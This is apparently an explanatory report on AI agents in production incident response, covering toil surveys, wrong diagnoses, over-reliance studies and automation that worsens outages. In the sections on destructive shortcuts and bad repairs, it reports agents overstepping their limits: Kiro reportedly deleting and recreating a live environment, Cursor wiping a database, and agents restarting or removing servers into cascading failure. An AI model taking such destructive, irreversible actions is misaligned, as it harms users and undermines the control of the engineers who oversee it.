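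People also create this kind of work for themselves. Reed often sees responders join an incident and start experimenting with AI, and suggests that an outage costing a company perhaps $1,000 a minute is a poor time to practise writing prompts.

### Has AI increased engineers' toil?

Reliability engineers use the word toil for the manual, repetitive work of keeping a service running. A widely repeated statistic appears to show that AI has increased toil, but sources report it differently. tianpan.co's *AI-Assisted Incident Response* reports that toil rose from 25% to 30% of engineering time at organisations that spent over $1 million on AI for incident response, because people had to verify the AI's output. Rootly (2026), a vendor's page, reports that toil in incident management rose "by 30%", which is a different claim because a rise from 25% to 30% is an increase of a fifth.

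The number comes from an annual survey by Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software. Catchpoint's press release for its 2025 report says the survey received 301 responses in July and August 2024 from professionals in many roles around the world, so the million-dollar condition looks like a later addition. In the same release, Leo Vasiliou, who wrote the report, said that the burden of operational tasks seemed to have grown for the first time in five years, and that people had expected AI to reduce toil, "not exacerbate it".

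The 30% probably covers all operational work, including the parts that take skill, rather than toil alone. The median for toil in the 2025 report was 20%, according to Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026), a blog post about the following year's results.

Catchpoint's survey can't show that AI caused the change in how people spent their time. It compared estimates from a few hundred volunteers with those from the year before, and many other things can change in a year, including who answers the survey. To attribute the change to AI, a researcher would have to compare similar teams with and without it, or follow the same teams as they adopted it. Catchpoint mentions a different explanation from Google's DORA research group, that AI speeds up valuable work and teams then fill the time they gain with more operational tasks. The survey also closed too early to provide much evidence about response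 agents, more than a year before AWS and Microsoft put theirs on general sale.

The next survey, published in Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), drew 418 responses in the summer of 2025. Median toil rose from 20% to 34%, but among respondents whose organisations had adopted AI, 49% said it had reduced their toil, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had increased their toil. If they are right, something other than AI caused the rise. With samples this small, some of the rise may just reflect a different mix of respondents.

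The differences between job levels are more relevant to clumsy automation. Among directors, 60% said AI had reduced toil and 10% said it had increased it. The figures were 38% and 23% among engineers who manage nobody, and 39% and 29% among team leads. Catchpoint suggests that directors notice the clearer reports and shorter meetings, while engineers run the tools, check the results and clean up when an automated step acts on incomplete data. This explanation is plausible and matches the table of added work above.

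NeuBird's survey found a similar gap, with 35% of executives but only 12% of practitioners saying that AI had significantly reduced toil. This gap overstates the disagreement, because 74% of executives but only 39% of practitioners said their organisation was actively using AI for incidents. If all four percentages refer to everyone in each group, about 47% of the executives who said their organisation used AI reported a significant reduction in toil, against about 31% of such practitioners. The executives' figure is then about one and a half times the practitioners', rather than nearly three times.

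Neither company reports when the extra work occurred during an incident, so an agent like the one in the invented example would count as a success in both surveys.

### Help that arrives with the alert

Google has built an agent that mostly avoids adding work at the busiest moments. Its AI Alert system intercepts an alert before it reaches a person. For about two minutes, it searches monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies in parallel. It then attaches what it found to the alert, including related anomalies, recent releases, similar past incidents and sometimes a possible cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the system favours verifiable facts over speculation and links each finding to its source. It can only read data, so it never has to ask for approval.

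In the invented example, this would remove the two minutes of prompting and the minute spent on the approval request. The links might cut the checking from two minutes to one. The first ten minutes would then need nine minutes of attention instead of thirteen, and the engineer could keep up.

If the page waits for the two-minute search to finish, engineers start work on every incident two minutes late, which is why Google keeps the time limit so short. The engineers also have to read the results, and better searching can produce a lot to read. When Google added machine-learning anomaly detection to the dashboards it generates for each incident, the number of findings nearly tripled (a 195% increase). The engineers seem to have coped, since Google reports that incidents with these dashboards ended sooner. Another Google tool instead gives the engineer a single credible lead, with steps for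 verifying it.

Enrichment helps most at the start, because it describes the system as it was when the alert fired. If the first rollback fails at minute 25 and the errors spread to another service, the engineer has to request a new search, then read and check the results in the middle of the outage.

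## Wrong diagnoses and the responders who rely on them

Google's alert system mostly attaches facts to alerts, and an engineer can check these by following a link. A diagnosis is harder to check because it is a claim about why those facts occurred. If responders believe a wrong diagnosis, they may spend the outage working on the wrong part of the system.

Alex Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic, where his job is to keep the company's language model, Claude, running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk that InfoQ published in August 2026, he says he now often asks Claude about a problem before he opens his dashboards. He calls it superhuman at gathering evidence, but doesn't trust it to work out causes.

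Palcuie's best example of Claude gathering evidence is from New Year's Eve, when server errors were rising on Claude Opus 4.5. He had written Claude a guide to how a request travels through the system, and another file told it where the company keeps its data. Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to a fault in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at the failing requests and noticed that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started that evening. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that shared an email template, and the other 3,800 had never sent anything. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug with the API team rather than page the account-abuse team.

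### How an agent gets the cause wrong

Palcuie's main example of failure is a recurring outage. When a user sends Claude a prompt, the servers process the whole prompt once and keep the intermediate results in a cache, so they don't repeat the work for every word of the answer. The cache is fragile, and when it breaks, the servers suddenly have to reprocess a great many prompts. On the graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together.

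Every time Palcuie asks what happened, Claude answers that request volume went up and the service needs more servers. But the broken cache caused the extra requests. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says that a note in its instruction file would fix this case, but that Claude would still mistake correlation for cause in the other 99 cases.

If capacity is the problem, users should be sending more prompts than before. If the cache is the problem, users should be sending about as many as usual, but the servers will find far fewer saved results. This is easy to look up, and Palcuie knows to check because he has been through this outage many times. Claude can read every graph, but it lacks that history and can't know unwritten things, such as why a team never tested its backup database.

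Palcuie admits that engineers make the same mistake, usually by blaming the latest release. His account is one person's recollection and includes no count of how often Claude was right. Newer models may do better on the cache problem.

Other wrong diagnoses come from missing data. Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's software subsidiary, uses agents for the first pass of an investigation. In *Shift-AI*, Aires describes an agent that analysed a failing service when the fault was in another service that the first had recently begun to depend on. Nobody had added the new dependency to the agent's information about the system, so the agent produced a plausible analysis of the wrong service, and nothing in the analysis indicated that information was missing. A human could have made the same mistake, but might have heard about the new dependency in conversation with colleagues.

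Agents can also have the right data and stick with the wrong explanation, an error called fixation that responders make too. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models in 48,000 simulated diagnoses of faults in two online services. The models received alerts and a map of each system, and the paper sorts their reasoning errors into 16 types. Two of these make up fixation: settling on one hypothesis too early, and failing to withdraw a claim after later evidence contradicts it. A third type, blaming the component that shows the symptom, resembles the mistake at Mercedes-Benz.io.

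Accuracy often improved when the researchers withheld traces, which record the calls between services. The models had been following the calls and ignoring other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. All six models are well behind those companies use in late 2026, so the list of errors is more useful than the scores. Stronger agents may still make some of the same errors. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that confirmed the connections between services were normal but didn't go on to check the gateway or the configuration.

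A wrong diagnosis may start with a person. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) describe a diagnostic system they built for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. In early trials, a single agent tended to settle on whatever cause the person reporting the fault had suggested. The same could easily happen in an incident channel if a responder writes that the nine o'clock release is probably to blame. The agent reads the message and returns with evidence about the release, and the responder mistakes this for independent confirmation.

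### Why a fluent wrong answer is hard to reject

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to tell how far to trust it. People normally judge information by cues such as its source, its age, noise in the data and conflicting evidence. A chatbot removes these cues by combining many sources into one paragraph, which sounds equally confident where it is right and where it is wrong. Reed makes a similar point about incidents, where people can tell how sure a colleague is from the hesitation in "I think we should do this".

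Endsley adds that people tend to anchor on the AI's recommendation and look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, rather than forming their own judgment separately and then comparing the two. This leads to confirmation bias. A responder who reads "capacity problem" will probably open the graph of request volume first, and that graph will appear to confirm the diagnosis.

Her description of what AI can do is out of date. She wrote about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she thought could only rephrase what it had stored and which usually gave no sources. Response agents now often link their claims to logs and graphs, which restores some of the missing cues. Links would not have helped much with the broken cache. Requests had doubled and errors had risen at the same moment, so the links would have supported both claims, and the mistake was in how the diagnosis connected them.

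A wrong diagnosis may also be mostly accurate. In one example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), file uploads failed and a model blamed a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Automatic scoring still rated the answer highly because it described the failed uploads correctly and shared many words with the true explanation. A tired engineer might accept the answer too, because the part that is easy to verify is correct.

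### What wrong predictions did to nurses

The best experiment on this comes from hospitals. David Woods, who studied automation surprises in cockpits in the 1990s, ran it with his Ohio State University colleagues Dane Morey and Mike Rayo. *npj Digital Medicine* published the results in June 2025, according to the university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025).

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care,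 AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for the patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university's own account gives rounder figures, a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

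The loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured changes in concern against how well participants told the two groups of patients apart without AI. Suppose that, unaided, participants rated their concern at 7 for a typical emergency patient and 4 for a typical stable one. A 100% loss would be a three-point drop, making the emergency patient look the same as the stable one. At 120%, the emergency patient would score 3.4 and look safer than the stable one.

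The nurses did badly even on cases that they found easy without AI. The algorithm had trouble with some of these cases, and the nurses could in principle have corrected it, but they followed it instead. Further analysis suggests that they could not reliably tell when the algorithm was wrong, and that they weren't being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to it.

Adding explanatory annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says it "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. In his talk, Reed discusses the study's chart and concludes that responders do better when AI gathers data and directs their attention than when it gives them a conclusion. This is reasonable if the main worry is a wrong conclusion, but annotations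 alone also helped less than the prediction did when the AI was right.

### Joint activity testing

The nurse study used what the Ohio State group calls joint activity testing, in which people do the task with the AI. The cases vary in difficulty, and the AI's advice ranges from good to badly wrong. The researchers look at how joint performance changes as the challenge increases, whereas most evaluations run an AI on a set of cases and report how often it is right. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say the aim is to anticipate how people and machines will cope in situations that nobody tested.

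An average would hide much of this. Take the middle of each range in the nurse study, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and imagine an AI that is always either very right or very wrong. If it is right in 90% of cases, the average effect is

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% = 43%

The average improvement looks large, but in one case out of ten the nurses can no longer tell an emergency from a stable patient. The average improvement disappears when the AI is right only about 64% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real predictions are often partly right.

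A company could run the same kind of test with old outages. It would choose some easy and some difficult incidents, prepare a correct, a partly correct and a wrong diagnosis for each, and give them to engineers who had not worked on those incidents. Another group would investigate without a diagnosis. The company would measure how many engineers found the real cause and how long the others pursued the wrong one. This takes far more work than testing the agent alone, as Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge about their own method.

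### Would engineers do the same?

Like the nurses, outage responders watch changing measurements from a distance and get an AI's conclusion alongside the data. But the nurses worked alone on historical cases, most were still students, and they could not investigate further before giving a rating. An engineer can run another query, ask the database team, or undo a release and see whether the errors stop. The 96% to 120% loss is therefore a poor estimate for outages, and probably too high for experienced engineers who know the service.

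*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a smaller medical experiment, also suggests caution about the size of the effect. Experts judged tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. This percentage understates how vulnerable the experts were to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or agreed with them. Time pressure left the rate about the same but made the resulting errors larger.

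The experts had committed to a judgment before they saw the AI's, while the nurses saw everything together, which could explain some of the difference. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on over-reliance, reports that people over-rely less on an AI when they decide before seeing its answer. It also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, although in other experiments explanations increased it.

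Some engineers can check a diagnosis much more easily than others. Palcuie can dismiss the capacity diagnosis in seconds, but he says a new member of the team will be swayed by it immediately. The responders in Reed's story who asked an AI for code in a language they didn't know were in the same position. The nurse result probably applies best to people like these, who also get the most from an agent. One of Palcuie's newer teammates, not yet trained for on-call work, used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

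Studies of engineers published in 2026 give some indirect evidence. In *Log-Insight* (2026), engineers at a company that had just deployed an AI diagnostic tool hesitated to act on its summaries during serious outages. The developers responded by adding an evidence section to every report, showing how often each clue appeared in the logs of failed and successful requests. Engineers said they adopted the tool mainly because they could check individual clues. Such a comparison is better than a bare link because it at least shows whether a clue is specific to the failures, but it would not separate cause from effect in the cache outage.

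*ARGUS* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, and reports that engineers verify each suggested command before running it. That is encouraging, but the finding comes from six engineers on one on-call team, assessing a tool their own organisation had built. Engineers who check every command can still accept a wrong diagnosis, because a command may work as intended but be run on the wrong service.

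Engineers' accounts of their own caution may also be unreliable. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026), most of the software engineers surveyed said they would not put AI code into production without human review. Yet 19 participants described habits of over-reliance, such as putting off work until a model became available again. The survey covered everyday development, so it is only weak evidence about outages. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment measuring how many wrong AI diagnoses on-call engineers catch, and this is the largest gap in the evidence.

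### Using several investigators

Teams usually guard against fixation by having more than one investigator. Lorin Hochstein, in Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, doubts that any single agent will ever escape fixation, since intelligent people don't. He thinks both people and agents need others to look at the problem from different perspectives. Sometimes one responder only has to ask how the others know that the problem is X and not Y.

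Seegers and colleagues' system for Volvo removes any suspected cause from the fault report, leaving only the symptoms. Four AI analysts then work in separate sessions. One builds a tree of possible causes, another looks for alternative explanations, a third follows the code and a fourth checks recent changes. The reporter's theory goes to a fifth analyst, which must look for evidence both for and against it. A hypothesis ranks higher if several analysts reach it separately.

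On 12 past incidents, the system put the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. It cost $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. A difference of two cases out of 12 could easily be luck. The individual cases are more informative. In one, the single agent followed the reporter's misleading theory. In another, the reporter was right, and only the analyst that had seen the theory produced a fully correct explanation, which the system would have missed if it had hidden the theory from every analyst.

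However, the analysts were not fully independent. To save money, the system extracted the evidence from each truck's recording once and gave every analyst the same summary. They could make further queries, but if the extraction missed something, several of them were likely to miss it too.

Suppose three investigators are each wrong in 20% of incidents. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of incidents. But if half of each investigator's errors come from a shared blind spot, such as a dependency missing from the system map, and the rest are independent, all three are wrong in about 10.1% of incidents. That is more than twelve times as often, although each investigator's error rate is still 20%. Investigators misled by the same blind spot will also tend to agree on the same wrong answer, and a system that ranks diagnoses by agreement will list that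 answer first.

Three copies of Claude looking at Palcuie's graphs would presumably all request more servers. A different model might not, but it would still miss the new dependency at Mercedes-Benz.io if it used the same map. Aires's team instructs its agents to look for missing context and for evidence against each hypothesis. This should catch some such errors, but an agent can't easily list what it was never told about.

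A human investigator adds the most when they know the system's history and have not yet read the agent's diagnosis. Someone who reads the diagnosis first will tend to anchor on it, as Endsley describes, which makes their opinion much less independent. One responder could therefore work from the agent's findings while another starts from the alert, and they could compare conclusions after a few minutes. An engineer who is alone for the first ten minutes can at least write down a guess before opening the agent's report.

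## How an agent's actions make an outage worse

A wrong diagnosis on its own wastes the responders' time but leaves the service as it was. If the agent can change production, the same mistake can lead it to take working servers out of use, delete data or overload a healthy service. The responders then have to deal with the agent's changes as well as the original fault.

Ordinary automation was making outages worse long before anyone connected a language model to production. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) looked for examples in the VOID, a public database of more than 10,000 incident reports. Nash searched for terms such as "load balancer" and "retry storm" and kept 189 of the 459 reports returned. Nash coded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or been part of the solution. The coding also covered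 whether people had to intervene by hand and whether automation came up in the follow-up work.

People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents, or about 142 if the percentage refers to the final set. Nash's slides give no percentages for the other roles. In its announcement of the research, the VOID (2024) says automation often had several roles in one incident. Automation made some incidents worse by causing retry storms (programs resending failed requests until they overload a service), interfering with access to logs, and interacting unexpectedly with other components.

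The 75% is not automation's failure rate, because when automation fixes a fault by itself, there is usually no outage to write about, and a search for "retry storm" will mostly find automation that failed. The research also predates the response agents now on sale, but these mechanisms don't depend on what kind of program makes the change. A large outage in 2025 showed several of them in detail.

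### Two programs changing the same record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of a program that didn't use AI started the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically. One program, the DNS Planner, writes plans that specify which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, carry out the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

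On the night of the outage, two Enactors interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| What happened | Live plan for DynamoDB's regional address |
|---|---|
| Enactor A confirms that plan 101 is newer than the live plan, then runs into long delays | 100 |
| The Planner writes many more plans, and Enactor B applies plan 150 everywhere | 150 |
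| Enactor A, still relying on its old check, applies plan 101 | 101 |
| Enactor B's clean-up deletes all plans much older than 150, including 101 | **None** |

DynamoDB's regional address now pointed to nothing, so new connections failed. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. Engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began.

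Both Enactors were working as designed. A had checked its plan, and B was deleting an obsolete plan. The weak point was the delay between A's check and its change, which was normally too short to matter.

A response agent may have a much longer delay because it spends minutes investigating. Suppose the agent at the online shop reads the state of the checkout software at 9:25 and decides to restore version 41. At 9:32, a responder releases version 43, which fixes the bug. The agent's rollback goes through at 9:35 and removes the fix. The errors return, and the responder concludes that version 43 didn't work. The agent could have avoided this by checking again just before the rollback and stopping if anyone had changed the software.

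An agent can also conflict with older automation. It might add servers to relieve a slow service while a cost-saving program removes them because they look idle. Rushby's kind of search, which tries every order of events, should be good at finding such conflicts in advance. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

### Retries that never catch up

The outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m. Engineers had repaired the DNS records nearly twelve hours before it ended.

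Much of the delay began in the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. This manager holds a lease on each server and keeps it by checking in with the server every few minutes. The check-ins depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB recovered, the manager tried to re-establish the leases across the region, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. Each timeout added more work to the queue, leading to what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

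To see why the manager couldn't recover by itself, suppose it can process 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. If 2,000 servers need leases at once, the first 500 get them. The other 1,500 attempts expire, and the manager adds 1,500 new ones behind them. If it doesn't discard the expired attempts, it spends the next 15 minutes working through them, and by then the new ones have expired too. No more servers get leases, although the manager is busy the whole time. Emptying the queue and admitting 500 servers at a time would get leases to the remaining 1,500 in another 15 minutes.

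AWS's engineers did something similar. They had no established procedure for this failure and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 every server in the region had a lease.

A response agent can fall into the same pattern if each failed repair adds work. Restarting a slow service may force it to reload its data, which keeps it slow for several minutes. An agent that checks too soon will see that the service is still slow and restart it again. Google's AI Operator takes a failed repair into account when it plans the next one, which should keep it from repeating exactly the same repair. But the next repair might still add load to the same service.

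### Removing healthy servers one at a time

Taking a group of servers out of service is a standard mitigation when the group is faulty, but it does harm when the group is healthy and only overloaded.

Suppose the online shop runs its checkout on ten equal groups of servers. They normally run at 60% of capacity, but a sale has pushed them to 70%, and all ten have slowed down. The agent treats a group as faulty if its average response time exceeds 95 milliseconds. It removes the slowest group, which is only slightly slower than the others, and the remaining nine have to share its work.

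Ten groups at 70% have enough work to keep seven groups completely busy, so after *k* removals

*load on each remaining group* = 7 / (10 − *k*)

Response times rise much faster than load, because requests spend longer waiting in line. In the simplest model of a queue, a request that takes 30 milliseconds on an idle server takes 30 / (1 − *load*) milliseconds on a busy one.

| Groups removed | Load on each remaining group | Average response time | How the agent reads it |
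|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100 ms | One group is faulty |
| 1 | 78% | 135 ms | Another group is faulty |
| 2 | 88% | 240 ms | The fault is spreading |
| 3 | 100% | Rises without limit | The fault is severe |

Each removal causes the symptoms that appear to justify the next. A fourth removal would leave six groups to do the work of seven, so at least one request in seven would fail even if no customer tried again. Customers' retries would add to the load.

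A capacity check could break the loop by calculating, before each removal, the load that the remaining groups would carry. With a limit of 80%, it would allow the first removal and block the second. The checkout would be slower than before but would keep working. A limit of 75% would block the first removal too, but it would also keep a group in service when it really was broken and returning errors to every customer. The check also has to use the current load, because if demand had already reached 75%, the first removal would take the other groups to 83%.

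A longer wait could also help. Suppose the monitoring shows the average of the past five minutes. One minute after the first removal, four of those minutes come from before the change, so the agent sees

(4 × 100 + 1 × 135) / 5 = 107 ms

This looks like a repair that hasn't quite worked. After five minutes the agent would see 135 milliseconds in all nine groups, which is good evidence that the removal made things worse, but it has to compare that figure with the ones from before the removal. An agent that only checks whether the alert has cleared will find it still firing after one minute and after five, so a longer wait will slow the removals but not stop them. Slowing them still has some value, because a ten-minute wait puts twenty minutes between the first removal and the third, and somebody may notice the problem in that time.

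The agent could have avoided the first mistake by comparing the ten groups. A single faulty group should stand out from the other nine, but all ten had slowed together.

AWS's load balancers had a similar problem on the morning of 20 October. They use automatic health checks to find and remove failed machines. The health checker was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had reached them, so some healthy machines failed their checks. Machines dropped out and came back as the results alternated. This put extra load on the health checker, which delayed its checks and triggered automatic failover between availability zones (separate sets of data centres). The failover removed more capacity, leaving some applications without enough. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back. AWS says it is adding "velocity control" to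 limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failover.

### The wrong repair, or a bad one

Some repairs do harm because they depend on something the outage has broken. On the same day, machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, couldn't refresh their login credentials. Redshift's automation responded to the expired credentials by replacing the machines, which would probably have worked on an ordinary day. But AWS was having trouble launching new machines, so the replacements got stuck, and the affected customers couldn't run queries. Staff finished restoring these systems at 4:05 the next morning, nearly fourteen hours after the main outage had ended.

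In a guest post for VentureBeat, Sayali Patil, who has built infrastructure automation at Cisco and Splunk, describes an AI agent making this kind of mistake. The agent detected that a service was responding slowly and restarted its servers. It lacked the information that three other services were handling peak traffic, that a shared pool of database connections was 87% full, and that a database was rebuilding an index. As the service came back, waiting requests hit it all at once, and the failure spread to other services. Patil does not name the company or say how long the outage lasted, but the account is plausible because restarting a slow service is an ordinary response.

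A wrong repair can also mostly waste time. If an agent had acted on the capacity diagnosis Claude kept giving Palcuie, it would have added servers while the cache stayed broken.

A fix can introduce a new fault even when responders have correctly diagnosed the original one. In Reed's story about the AI-written Go code, the responders knew that the Go service was leaving some data untagged. The task was small and well defined, and Reed says he would have expected AI to do it well. But the team knew little Go, and the person who wrote the service had left long before. After the second incident, the team had to deploy the service two or three times and then spend days on further repairs.

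Reed estimates from those extra days that the AI's code doubled or tripled the length of the incident. The team might have written equally bad Go by hand, but that would have taken longer, and the team might have asked for help sooner. Reed says the incident commander would probably have found someone who knew Go if the team had mentioned that it was using AI.

### Destructive shortcuts and the Kiro outage

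Deleting a faulty system and rebuilding it is often the quickest way to get rid of a problem that nobody understands. Engineers routinely do this with test copies. In production, users lose the service until the new system is ready, and they may permanently lose data.

An agent may have made an outage worse at AWS in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, engineers allowed AWS's AI coding tool, Kiro, to make certain changes. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper, as quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and described two such outages in recent months as "small but entirely foreseeable".

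In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or manual change. It called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon didn't mention the 13 hours or the deletion in the reply, although a spokesperson told Reuters that the event was "brief".

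The two accounts agree that an AWS service went down in December and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. Amazon doesn't deny that the engineer was using Kiro. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that employees said AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the change hadn't needed a second person's approval, as it normally would. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is consistent with the employees' account.

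Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's could both be right. The permissions determined what Kiro could do, but they don't explain why it would delete a live system to solve a problem. A person with those permissions could have done the same, but an experienced engineer would probably have looked for a less drastic repair first. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If so, somebody had either changed the default or approved the action, perhaps without realising what it involved, but it isn't clear from either account which happened.

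It is also unclear whether the "issue" was an urgent incident or routine maintenance. Either way, the outage is relevant to response agents, because they have the same broad permissions and work under more time pressure.

An agent can also finish a destructive action before anyone has time to object. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The agent doesn't appear to have been responding to an outage, but a responder watching it would have had little chance of stopping it.

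### Repairs that destroy evidence

A restart can end an outage but also remove the best clues to its cause. Suppose a shop's payment service has stopped responding because thousands of requests are stuck waiting for one another. The service's memory contains a record of what each request is waiting for. The agent restarts the service, which restores payments within two minutes but erases the record. If the service stops again the following evening, the engineers will have almost nothing from the first outage to help them find the cause.

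Restarting a service before saving a copy of its memory isn't always a mistake. Human responders also restart services before they understand the fault, because customers are waiting. If saving the copy takes a minute and one payment in ten is failing, the team has to decide whether the copy is worth another minute of failed payments. It probably is if the fault keeps coming back, but it may not be if the fault is rare. An agent that judges success by whether the alert clears has no reason to save anything unless someone has told it to.

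Agents can also make it hard to tell what fixed a problem by making several changes quickly. If an agent restarts a service, undoes a release and adds servers within five minutes, and the errors then fall, any one or combination of those changes could have worked, or the fault could have cleared by itself. The team may keep all three changes because nobody wants to find out which one mattered. A person making the changes by hand would usually work slowly enough to see some effect from each.

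### Repairs that hide a growing fault

Automation can contain a fault so well that nobody notices the fault getting worse. Reed describes an autopilot correcting for a mechanical problem with an aircraft's rudder. It applies more and more correction to keep the aircraft flying straight, so everything looks normal to the pilots. When it reaches its limit, it switches off, and the aircraft suddenly swings to one side. Reed sees a similar risk in autoscaling, which adds servers automatically as load rises and can send a rush of requests to the services behind them.

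A response agent could do this with restarts. Suppose the shop's ten groups of servers have a memory leak, a bug that slowly uses up their memory, and the agent restarts a group whenever its memory is nearly full. A restart takes five minutes. If each group needs one every *T* minutes, the average number of groups out of service is 10 × 5 / *T*. The total work stays the same.

| Minutes between restarts of each group | Groups out of service, on average | Load on each remaining group | Restarts per day |
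|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 71% | 29 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 74% | 144 |
| 50 | 1 | 78% | 288 |
| 25 | 2 | 88% | 576 |
| 17 | 2.9 | 99% | 847 |

When the leak becomes ten times as fast, the interval falls from 500 minutes to 50, but the load rises by only seven percentage points and customers would hardly notice. If the leak then triples in speed, the service has almost no capacity left. In practice it would fail sooner, because restarts would sometimes coincide.

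Every restart in the table succeeds in clearing the memory alert. If the company counted each one as an incident resolved without human help, its total would rise from 29 a day to 847 as the service approached collapse. Companies that publish such totals, as Microsoft does, would therefore need to separate repeated repairs from new incidents before using the totals as evidence that a service is healthy.

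The restarts are useful because they give engineers time to find the leak, but the engineers have to know about the restarts. If the agent pages an engineer only when a restart fails, the engineer might first hear of the problem when the service is almost full.

### How few cases are public

Few public accounts describe a response agent making an outage worse, and each of those above has gaps. The parties dispute what happened with Kiro, which is mainly a coding tool. Patil's company is anonymous, and in Reed's story, people chose to deploy the AI's code.

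People associate AI with some outages in which the reported problem was not agents responding to an outage. In November 2026, several American institutions had outages that *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) link to patches for security flaws. AI had found the flaws, but the reported problem was with the patches and how people rushed them out.

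Cases may be scarce partly because agents still change very little. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the tool calls made by the triage agent for Kiro's own servers only read data. The team can put controls on the rest, about one call in 32. This is reassuring about that agent, though a single deletion can do more damage than thousands of reads.

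Another possible reason for the small number of cases is that companies don't record the agent's part. Patil says that an incident report may list a restart or a full connection pool without mentioning that an agent caused it. Companies also have little incentive to publish embarrassing details, and Amazon issued its statement only after a newspaper had reported the outage. The small number of cases therefore can't show whether harmful repairs are rare, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many repairs agents attempt.

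In August, Hochstein (2026) still treated the worst case as a prediction in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to resolve many incidents, then meet one too complex for them and make it worse with repeated repair attempts before any human gets involved.

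## Taking over from an agent in the middle of an outage

An engineer who joins an outage after an agent has tried to fix it has more to work out than one who answers the first alert. The original fault may still be there, and some of the errors may come from changes the agent made. The engineer has to find out what went wrong first, what the agent changed, what state the system is in now, and whether the agent is still acting.

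Suppose the online shop is holding a sale, and its ten groups of servers are running at 85% of capacity. At 8:00 p.m., one payment in ten starts failing because a login credential for one of the shop's card processors has expired. The agent attributes the failures to the afternoon's release and restores the previous version, which doesn't help. It then takes two groups of servers out of service because they have logged slightly more errors than the others. When that also fails, it pages an engineer, who logs in at 8:30.

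| What the engineer has to work out | The answer at 8:30 | Why it is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
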